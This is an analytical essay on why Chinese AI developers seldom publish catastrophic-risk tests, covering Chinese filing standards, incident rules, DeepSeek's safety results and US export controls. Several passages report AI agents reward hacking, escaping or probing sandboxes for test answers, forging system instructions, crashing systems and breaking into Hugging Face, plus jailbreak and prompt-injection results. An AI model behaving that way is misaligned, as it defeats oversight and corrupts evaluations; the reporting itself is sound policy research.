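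A company can publish something basic about catastrophic risk without a large safety team or a leading model, so size is a less convincing explanation than it looks. Elon Musk's company xAI received an F overall, and the institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but it still published about two pages of scores for Grok 4.1 on biological, chemical and cyber benchmarks. The developers of the open-weight model Beam published a catastrophic-risk assessment, though Beam is much weaker than Large 4 on the benchmarks Mistral chose, scoring 2.9% against 19.7% on a private test of code quality and 34% against 51% on an index of cyber skills. These examples don't show that such companies could do proper testing, such as OpenAI's retraining experiment.

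### The fairest Chinese match

DeepSeek is Mistral's closest match on capability. Tom's Hardware reported that the preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on a general index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 39 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 36 for an updated V4 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 44 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 45.

I think Z.ai is the fairer match for Mistral overall, because the two have more in common. Both are independent developers that release flagship weights and sell access to businesses. They share some customers, since Mistral began offering GLM-5.3 alongside its own models in August 2026. Both signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, and the institute found that neither had done so by June 2026. Both have reported cyber skills as an achievement.

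In that comparison, the Chinese company comes out slightly ahead. Z.ai scored 0.88 in the index and Mistral 0.33, and Z.ai answered the institute's survey while Mistral did not. Both got an F for risk assessment. If being Chinese made a company much more secretive about catastrophic risk, one would expect Mistral to do better. But Mistral could be unusually quiet for a Western developer, and comparing two companies can't rule that out. Cohere's content-focused tests are some evidence that Mistral isn't unusual.

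Z.ai must satisfy Chinese content rules and has reason to worry about American export controls, neither of which applies to Mistral in the same way. Mistral may have to give the AI Office a report that nobody else will read in full. The companies could therefore have produced similar documents for different reasons. For instance, Mistral's leaders may doubt the danger, while Z.ai's regulator may ask about something else. The comparison still weakens any argument that infers a cause found only in China from a missing weapons test, because Mistral's Large 3 lacked one too.

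## Do Chinese rules explain the focus on content?

Z.ai and Mistral publish about equally little on weapons, but only Z.ai must satisfy a Chinese regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public in China, and that regulator's tests are about content. To pass them, companies write test questions, train staff and learn an official vocabulary. According to the regulatory explanation, they reuse this work when they later describe a model's safety in a technical report, so the report covers harmful language, which the regulator asked about, and leaves out nerve agents.

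### Which services have to file

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven agencies led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through a chatbot or an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

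The rules therefore don't cover a model that stays in a laboratory or a service that only foreign customers can use. The Measures don't mention model weights. On a plain reading, a company that posts weights for people abroad to download isn't providing a service to the mainland public, so that act alone doesn't trigger any duty.

The filing duty is narrower still. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment of every generative AI service before it opened to the public. The final Article 17 requires one only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). That covers a chatbot anyone can use, but presumably not a tool for one factory's engineers.

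So whether a service needs an assessment depends much more on its influence on the public than on what its model can do. A weak chatbot with millions of users has to file an assessment, while a specialised model that could help design a pathogen might not if only a few companies had access to it. The EU's test for systemic risk, by contrast, starts from the computing power used in training, a rough proxy for ability.

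Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity, or spreads false information. They also have to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and personal rights, and make their services more accurate and transparent. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer the service.

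### What the tests measure

The Interim Measures don't explain how to assess a model. TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, explained how in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company that files must assess itself against each provision, or hire someone to do it, and submit a report. If it does the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal part must sign the report.

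The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all the test figures.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the company samples it. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use that source. It samples the data again after collection. People then check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be clean, and software checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean.

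The company then tests the model itself, using questions that it writes or gathers:

| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies contain none of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies |
| Model refuses questions that it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions that it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

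People judge one sample of replies and software judges another, and at least 90% of each sample has to pass. The company should update the banks at least once a month. It should also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords and update it every week.

The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid politics, because the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects. This may be why some of the chatbots that Colville tested for the China Media Project gave him the government's position on Uyghur culture instead of declining to answer.

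These numbers look strict, but it is unclear how much legal force they have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 document as a recommended standard. The standard's main text contains the 90% pass mark, while the sizes of the banks and the refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, notes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models. Companies probably follow the figures anyway, because they need the regulator's approval and the figures show them how to get it.

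They also know the tests well. Zhipu, now Z.ai, helped draft the 2024 requirements, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard.

### How many of the 31 risks concern catastrophe?

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The last column is the number of risks in each group times the minimum number of questions per risk.

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk, at least | Questions in group, at least |
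|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

None of the 31 mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. But a tester could apply four of them to a dangerous reply: promoting terrorism or extremism, endangering national security, endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. A model that gave instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably fail under at least one of these.

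But the tester would only learn that the model had written the recipe. The standard has no test of whether the instructions would work, whether they go beyond what a person could find in a library, or whether the model would supply them after someone had trained its refusals away. In all the tests, the tester asks the model questions and judges its replies. The model isn't given tools and a long task, which is how evaluators usually test for hacking skills and loss of control.

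The pass mark is also badly suited to catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's question bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. The model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. An average like this is a reasonable measure for insults or copyright, but with weapons, even one useful answer to the wrong person may be too many.

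Elsewhere, the standard covers cybersecurity, but only attacks on the model. Providers have to check the model for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has planted), audit the software they build on, and watch for users who try to hijack the model through its inputs. They don't have to find out whether the model could carry out attacks itself.

In the general provisions of its 2024 requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These are roughly the risks that American developers test for. But this instruction is in chapter 4, and the assessment that a company submits covers only chapters 5 to 8. The instruction came with no test questions or pass mark, so a company could file without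 acting on it. The 2025 standard omits it. TC260 discusses such dangers in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and is not used in the filing tests.

### From the filing to the report

By the time a company has filed, it has thousands of test questions, software that recognises the 31 risks, and staff experienced in judging replies. Running these tests on one more model costs very little. Testing biological capability would mean hiring biologists, writing questions that are themselves sensitive, and working out which scores would be worrying. If someone at the company then has a week to write a safety section, the material they already have is about content.

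The vocabulary can carry over too. Huawei's "safe" version of DeepSeek's R1 fits this well. Huawei Cloud helped draft both the 2024 and the 2025 documents, and the kinds of speech it built the model to avoid resemble entries on the list. This is suggestive, but a company in any country might cover toxic speech and illegal behaviour in a safety section. A technical report whose test questions or categories matched those in the same company's filing would be stronger evidence, but filings aren't public.

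In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, calls Chinese regulation "unusually well developed" for generative AI services hosted in China, particularly on political censorship and monitoring. This supports the premise of the explanation, but Webster is writing about whether Beijing will stop companies from releasing weights, and he doesn't discuss why technical reports focus on content. He also points out that models have some political discipline built into their weights, so the rules affect people abroad who download a model that Chinese regulators never assessed for them.

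Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, also read the rules as mainly targeting harmful content and security and doing little to prevent catastrophe. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index put more of the blame on companies and called deference to government "complete passivity". The two criticisms are compatible, because a company can choose to assess only the risks that regulators ask about, even when regulators ask about the wrong ones.

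### Rules that could discourage disclosure

The filing rules might explain why safety sections focus on content, but not why most reports have no safety section. Other Chinese rules could help explain that if they make it risky to publish bad news.

One candidate is the incident-reporting measures the CAC issued in September 2025. They apply to all network operators in China, including foreign ones, once an incident is severe enough, for example if it affects the personal information of more than a million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. Others have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, which then has an hour to pass on the most serious cases, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025).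 The deadlines are tight, but the reports go to the authorities, and the measures don't require anyone to inform the public.

Colville, who now follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks this matters for AI accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI gave its own account. He argues that in China both the developer and the victim would report to the state, so the public could not rely on either for information. He acknowledges that the United States also has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose such incidents publicly.

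The measures have little bearing on dangerous-capability tests, though. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has negative effects on the country, society or the economy. An AI agent that escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers could qualify, but a test result showing that a model can write a cyberattack would not, because nothing has been harmed. The incident rules could therefore explain why a report leaves out an accident, but not why it has no weapons test.

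The rules on software vulnerabilities come closer to AI evaluation, because finding flaws is one of the skills that cyber tests measure. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 shows how they might work. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities when it announced the model on 14 August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, 53 of these were listed as disclosed on 18 August and 2,383 as still under embargo, with 1,097 of the total rated critical or high in severity. Contributors besides Z.ai included a company called Clouditera Security, which had submitted 56% of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University, which had submitted 325.

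Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Colville reads this as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose needs the government's permission. That is plausible, since Beijing regulates how researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities. But he doesn't cite an order to take the ledger down, and Z.ai may have had another reason. Anyone who knows that an open-source project has an unfixed critical flaw can go looking for it, so a careful company might choose to say less without any pressure from the state. This second reason is somewhat weaker if the ledger named only flaws that were already public, as Z.ai claimed, and gave only totals for the embargoed ones.

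Official attitudes could also discourage disclosure without any written rule. In September 2025, experts cited in Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* said that the authorities' vigilance about AI threats makes Chinese companies discreet, because they don't want to damage market confidence. One of them, Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, said the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, while a Chinese company with a model known to be risky would struggle to win over regulators and investors.

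Sun's account explains why a company in San Francisco might publish the same evidence that a company in Hangzhou might withhold. But it is hard to test, because a company that kept quiet to avoid trouble would not say so. It also combines regulation and commercial interest, and her remarks don't show which matters more.

### Where the explanation falls short

Neither the Interim Measures nor the filing standards forbid a developer to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test. The Measures do require officials and assessors who take part in assessments and inspections to keep the company's secrets confidential, but this duty doesn't stop the company from publishing its own results.

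In the same announcement that launched the ledger, Z.ai published results on GLM-5.3's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It claimed a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it gave for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Nobody had independently verified the results.

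Z.ai also warned publicly that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). All the rules described above were in force at the time. The company later took down its list of flaws, so any pressure seems to have concerned individual vulnerabilities, not measurements of the model's abilities. Moonshot's publication of a cyber score in October supports the same conclusion.

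The case is weaker evidence about other risks. Z.ai presented hacking ability as a benefit to defenders, promising to audit open-source projects and offering the most sensitive functions to verified users. A company could not present a model's skill with biological weapons as favorably, so it might feel free to publish hacking results and still fear the official reaction to biological ones.

Chinese companies also publish unflattering material that no rule requires. Colville found in technical papers from 2026 that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all reported agents using network access to look for answers outside their tests. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub although other routes were closed to it, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. A company afraid to admit any loss of control would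 have left this out. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another company. Such incidents may never have happened, but they are also the ones most likely to be reported to the authorities, so their absence from technical papers is only weak evidence that none occurred.

Much of what these reports describe also falls outside the filing duty. A technical report on an open-weight model is written for developers around the world who might download the model, and the Interim Measures don't regulate its release to them. Even if the company has run the content tests for its Chinese chatbot, nothing requires it to use the regulator's categories in a report for foreign readers. It could add a section on weapons without changing its filing.

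The strongest evidence against this explanation is that most reports omit even the content tests. A company that follows the standard has at least three results for its chatbot: the share of acceptable replies, the refusal rate and the rate of unnecessary refusals. If reports simply reused the filing work, most would include these numbers, but SemiAnalysis found safety results for very few releases. Many of the rest are minor variants that never needed their own filing, but DeepSeek's V4 is a flagship, and its report has none of these numbers.

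Companies may have simple reasons not to publish these numbers. The numbers partly measure how reliably a model avoids politically forbidden answers, and a high score would not impress many customers in Europe or America. A result of 93% also looks unremarkable when the pass mark is 90%. Either way, the company chooses to leave the numbers out, and the rules that require the tests can't explain that choice.

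Content tests are also common where Chinese rules don't apply, as in Cohere's safety tests for Command A. Content benchmarks are cheap and easy to find, so a developer with little interest in catastrophic risk may end up using them in any country. China's rules probably strengthen this habit. They also add political subjects to the tests, which is the part of the pattern that regulation explains best.

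### Doing what the state requires and no more

The regulatory explanation could still hold, because Chinese companies may do only what the state requires. The state requires content tests, so they run them. It doesn't require publication, so they seldom publish, and it doesn't require tests for weapons or loss of control, so most don't run them. This version fits the facts, including the missing content scores, better than one that relies on a ban on publishing or a habit of copying from the filing.

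OpenAI, Google and Meta did more than the law required of them in 2025, so the rules alone don't explain why Chinese companies do only the minimum. The companies may believe that safety is the government's responsibility, which is close to what the index reviewers meant by passivity. They may also be short of staff, have customers who don't care about safety, or think the danger is low. Mistral also did no more than EU rules required for Large 3.

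If this reply is right, companies would test for catastrophic risk if the state required it. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025, argue that the state could do so through its existing filing system, which requires both documents and tests. The regulator could add a frontier safety policy to the required documents. At a minimum, the policy would name several levels of dangerous capability beyond what the current model can do and set out safeguards for each. The regulator could also add catastrophic-risk evaluations to the tests, for instance by requiring companies to run those already developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute.

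They make the case in the government's own terms. Chinese law divides the handling of emergencies into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A safety policy with thresholds counts as prevention, and regular testing counts as early warning. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They also cite TC260's 2024 sentence on malware and weapons as a precedent, and suggest that the committee turn it into a proper standard.

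Chinese law appears to let regulators require tests for catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures allow them to write rules for different types and grades of AI service, and regulators who can require 50 questions on each kind of discrimination could also require 50 on pathogens. Making the tests good would be harder. Companies would be testing themselves, which Zhang and colleagues concede can lead to underreporting. A bank of 50 questions with a 90% pass mark would also be a poor test of whether a model helps people make weapons, so regulators would need evaluators with skills that content review doesn't require.

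Using the filing system would also leave a gap, because the duty to file depends on offering a service to the mainland public, and an open-weight model can be dangerous without one. A developer that released weights abroad without running a public chatbot in China would not have to file, however capable the model was. The gap is small for now, because the main developers run chatbots in China, but closing it would take a rule about releasing weights. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop open-weight releases, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not find the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

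Even if the regulator adopted the whole proposal, technical reports might not change. The new results would go into the same files as the content scores, and companies could still leave them out of their reports.

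## Do Chinese developers run tests they do not publish?

Fear of US export controls or of alarming customers can explain a missing result only if the company ran the test, so it matters whether Chinese developers have unpublished results.

There is little doubt that Chinese developers run content tests they do not publish, since any company that opens a chatbot to the public in China has to run them and most of the scores never appear. It is less clear whether they privately run dangerous-capability tests, because no Chinese rule requires them and there is little direct evidence that companies do so.

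### An unnamed source on DeepSeek

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for offensive cyber ability and self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers. The claim came from one unnamed source, and DeepSeek released no results.

The claim is plausible because it is specific about the kinds of test, and a company that already measures its models on programming problems could easily run a basic hacking test. But someone close enough to DeepSeek to know about the tests might also want the company to look responsible. The quality of the tests is also unknown. An evaluation of "offensive cyber ability" could be an afternoon of puzzles from hacking contests or several weeks in which specialists push the model to attack realistic networks.

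A co-author of the paper by Zhang and colleagues on Chinese AI rules, writing in a personal capacity, knew of an anonymous claim that DeepSeek ran unpublished tests for catastrophic risk. The co-author still put the chance that it ran state-of-the-art ones at less than one in five, but gave no reasoning, so the estimate is best treated as the opinion of someone who follows the field closely.

The source and the sceptic could both be right, because DeepSeek may have run simple tests that fall well short of the state of the art. Such tests are only a little better than none for public safety, since they can miss a dangerous ability. But they are enough for the explanations in which companies deliberately withhold results, because a company might prefer to keep even a rough hacking score from Washington.

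The safety evaluations that Z.ai apparently ran on GLM-5 before its release are another hint, but they may have been ordinary content tests.

### DeepSeek's safety results in *Nature*

DeepSeek has published one detailed account of safety testing. It released its reasoning model R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story that also ran in *Scientific American*, called R1 probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

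The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has a long safety section in which DeepSeek acknowledges that sharing a model openly creates a risk of misuse and describes the filter on its own hosted service. Software compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, checks the conversation against 11 safety standards, and the service can then retract the answer. One standard covers advice on hacking and on making weapons or controlled biochemicals.

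DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter, in four ways:

- It compared R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks, which cover subjects such as bias, hate speech, self-harm and dangerous instructions.
- It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for 1,120 questions in total.
- It translated those questions into 50 languages, which produced a set of 9,330.
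- It combined the questions with 2,232 ready-made jailbreak templates.

For the tests with its own questions, DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and reported that GPT-4o agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The table gives the share of replies that the judge rated unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe replies, direct questions | Unsafe replies, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
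| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek classed R1 without the filter as "relatively unsafe", along with GPT-4o. The unfiltered figures apply to downloaded copies, and DeepSeek advised developers who run R1 themselves to build a similar filter. With the filter, R1 gave few unsafe answers to jailbreaks, mainly because the system rejected 87.3% of those prompts.

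DeepSeek describes some results more favourably than the numbers justify. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter. Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's replies in that category were unsafe, a higher share than for discrimination or ethics.

These are content tests, even those on terrorism and cybercrime. The safety section contains no test of hacking ability, help with biological weapons or self-replication. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature community site, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all of it was static testing, whereas real attackers adapt. The objection applies even to the jailbreak test, because its templates were written in advance and didn't change when the model refused.

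### Did the results already exist?

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added clarifications about R1's safety and training data in response to comments from peer reviewers. It is unclear from the article whether the reviewers wanted new experiments or a fuller account of old ones. If DeepSeek already had the results, peer review led it to publish tests it had previously left out. If it ran the tests for the journal, the episode shows only that it could run them when it had a reason to.

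The dates suggest that DeepSeek did much of the work after releasing R1. It took four of the six benchmark scores from an independent testing site in April 2025. It also ran its own questions on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, a month after R1. DeepSeek may have tested R1 earlier and added newer competitors later, as researchers often do, but the comparison as published did not exist when R1 was released.

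DeepSeek must have done some safety work earlier, though. It trained R1 using a model that scored replies for safety. It had built that model from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. Developers who train a model this way normally check whether the training worked, so DeepSeek probably had some internal measure of R1's safety before the release.

DeepSeek probably also had a set of test questions that it has never published. The R1 paper groups harms into discrimination, illegal and criminal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and ethics. None of these is political, although political content comes first in the filing tests. DeepSeek's user agreement, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes, bars users from prompting the chatbot for content that subverts state power, undermines national unity or insults martyrs. DeepSeek surely tested how R1 responds to such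 prompts before offering it to the Chinese public, so it can't have shown the journal all its tests. The R1 paper is therefore fairly good evidence of unpublished content tests.

For dangerous capabilities, the paper is weak evidence the other way. DeepSeek's safety section would have been the natural place for results on hacking or self-replication, and the newspaper's source described such tests in the same month that *Nature* published the paper. DeepSeek may have run the tests too late to include them, or withheld the results from the journal. The tests may also have been too slight to report, or the source may have been wrong.

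The paper does show that DeepSeek will publish an embarrassing number in some circumstances. The 85.9% unsafe rate was by far the worst in its comparison, about seven times the rate for OpenAI's o1. But the 4.3% rate for the filtered service made that number less damaging, and publication in *Nature* was a considerable reward for openness. People had already downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face when the paper came out, so the warning came too late for many of them.

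DeepSeek scored zero on three Stanford CRFM measures: evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release, naming outside evaluators, and setting risk thresholds. A company can earn the last two points without any testing by stating that it used no outside evaluators or set no thresholds, but DeepSeek didn't state that either. Admitting it had done nothing would be bad publicity, so its silence doesn't show that it had something to hide.

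### V3.2, eleven weeks later

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, eleven weeks after the *Nature* paper. Its announcement emphasised reasoning and agent tasks, and claimed gold-medal results in international mathematics and programming contests (DeepSeek, 2025). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reports that the model performs on par with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Like Hashim, the sceptical co-author found no documented safety testing.

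Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the missing content scores. DeepSeek already had the 1,120 questions, the jailbreak templates and an automated judge. It says it built the question set to monitor its models' overall safety. Running the same tests on V3.2 would probably have taken a few days, and adding one table to the report would have taken less. DeepSeek either didn't run the tests or didn't think the results were worth including.

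The simplest difference between the two papers is that R1's had to satisfy reviewers, while DeepSeek published the V3.2 report itself. If DeepSeek's earlier openness had come from a settled policy, its next major report would probably have included at least a short safety section. The V3.2 report had none, and neither did V4's in April 2026. The *Nature* paper looks like an exception prompted by the journal, which suggests that outside demand can draw out content results fairly easily.

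A journal probably couldn't get a serious test of biological or hacking capability as easily, because few developers could supply one quickly. If a developer produced one within weeks of a reviewer's request, it almost certainly had the test already. The R1 paper gives no sign that DeepSeek had one.

Transformer said DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. If so, a good test would have given a reassuring result, and publishing it would have answered critics who called the release irresponsible. DeepSeek published no such result, which slightly favours the view that it didn't have one. But a company might hold back a reassuring result because it worries that, after publishing one, people would notice its silence about a later, stronger model.

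American developers had warned that their best models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. DeepSeek claimed that V3.2 matched one of those models, which gave it more reason to test for the same ability, even if it believed that its benchmarks overstated what V3.2 could do.

### What companies write about misbehaving agents

Technical papers from 2026 contain more about loss of control than their safety sections suggest. Colville looked through them for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In a 2016 example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the race.

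Besides the reports from Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek of agents looking for answers outside their tests, Colville's review covers companies that disclosed less:

- Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early training, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It didn't mention agents leaving a sandbox, the closed environment where they are supposed to work, in search of answers.
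- MiniMax wrote openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots. It said nothing about whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

Most of these observations don't come from dangerous-capability tests. The developers noticed the behaviour because it interfered with training. An agent that finds the answer online gets a reward without learning to solve the problem, and an agent that crashes the system holds up an expensive training run. Engineers would want to fix both problems even if they never thought about catastrophic risk, and other engineers would want to read how they did it. The papers are therefore good evidence that the companies monitor their agents and write about reliability, but weak evidence of a hidden programme of safety tests.

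These accounts suggest that developers have seen more than they publish, at least about individual episodes. A company that knows its model tried to forge system instructions, as DeepSeek's did, has logs that outsiders would like to read, because a few sentences in a paper can't convey how often such things happened or what else the model tried. But records of accidents during training are not planned measurements, and a company can have thousands of them without knowing how dangerous its model is.

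Moonshot's omission is the most suggestive single gap. In August 2026 an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that let the model reach a list of selected websites. Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may have seen similar behaviour and left it out of its report. Or it may have trained the model in environments without internet access, where the behaviour could not occur. Colville concludes that technical papers are useful but are not a reliable way to learn about incidents.

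### The test Alibaba published

Alibaba's work is closest to a deliberate test for loss of control. In June 2026 its Qwen team concluded, in a paper on how to reward coding agents, that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. In late September, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of Alibaba's latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. The researchers tested how inclined each model was to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined, and Qwen3.8 also made such attempts, according to Colville. The researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

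This was a planned test of several models, including Alibaba's own flagship, for the same unwanted behaviour, rather than a report of an accident. Alibaba may have chosen the subject partly for reliability, since a model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. The result was also awkward for a competitor whose model did worse than Qwen3.8. Still, Alibaba published a result that didn't flatter its own model without being required to.

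The paper also shows that a company's technical reports can understate its testing even when it isn't hiding anything. A reader who checked only model reports would have missed the comparison. The comparison doesn't help much with older models, because someone who downloaded one in April couldn't have used a result published in September.

### Where silence could be deliberate

The evidence varies a lot by type of risk. Chinese developers almost certainly have unpublished content scores, but fear of export controls is a poor explanation for withholding them.

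The strongest case that Chinese developers deliberately withhold test results concerns hacking. Z.ai and Moonshot have shown that Chinese companies can test for it, and a newspaper's source claimed that DeepSeek did so too. But Z.ai and Moonshot published their scores, which is hard to explain if fear of Washington is strong enough to keep the whole industry from publishing. If the source was right, DeepSeek withheld its results, perhaps for reasons specific to the company. The case for an unpublished self-replication test is weaker, because it rests on the same source without comparable examples from other companies.

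There is hardly any evidence that Chinese developers run unpublished tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. The newspaper's source described none, DeepSeek reported none when reviewers prompted it to write about safety, and the Future of Life Institute found none for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. This doesn't prove that nobody ran such tests, since a company could have kept them secret. But strategic silence can explain the missing results only if the tests took place, while small teams or a low estimate of the danger could explain them without that assumption.

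## Do US export controls give a reason for silence?

A Chinese developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model might not want the US government to know. The Commerce Department can tighten export controls on advanced chips for whole countries, or it can put a single company on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending that company controlled goods without a licence. A company could reasonably fear that publishing a test of whether its model can help make weapons would help officials justify either step.

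For this fear to explain the missing results, four things need to be true:

- American officials pay attention to evidence about Chinese models.
- Evidence of a dangerous ability makes them more likely to impose restrictions.
- A company's own tests would tell them something they couldn't easily find out themselves.
- They treat a company that publishes nothing better than one that publishes a bad result.

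### How closely Washington watches

American officials do pay attention to Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

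Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs both CAISI and the export controls, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. A developer in Hangzhou could fairly conclude that officials would use any bad result against it. But Lutnick complained that DeepSeek's models were weak and insecure. He didn't claim they were dangerously capable, and he announced no new controls with the results.

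Congress went further in April 2026, when two House committees opened a joint investigation of Chinese models, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In the foreword to the committees' November 2026 report, the chairmen warn that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They add that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

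So American politicians do cite hacking ability as a reason to worry about a Chinese company, but the chairmen based this claim on an American developer and on NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Z.ai had published its own hacking scores a month before the American developer reported its finding. The chairmen also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A developer can't prevent that kind of evidence by leaving a chapter out of its technical report.

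### What has led to restrictions so far

The known cases involving Chinese AI developers rest on other grounds:

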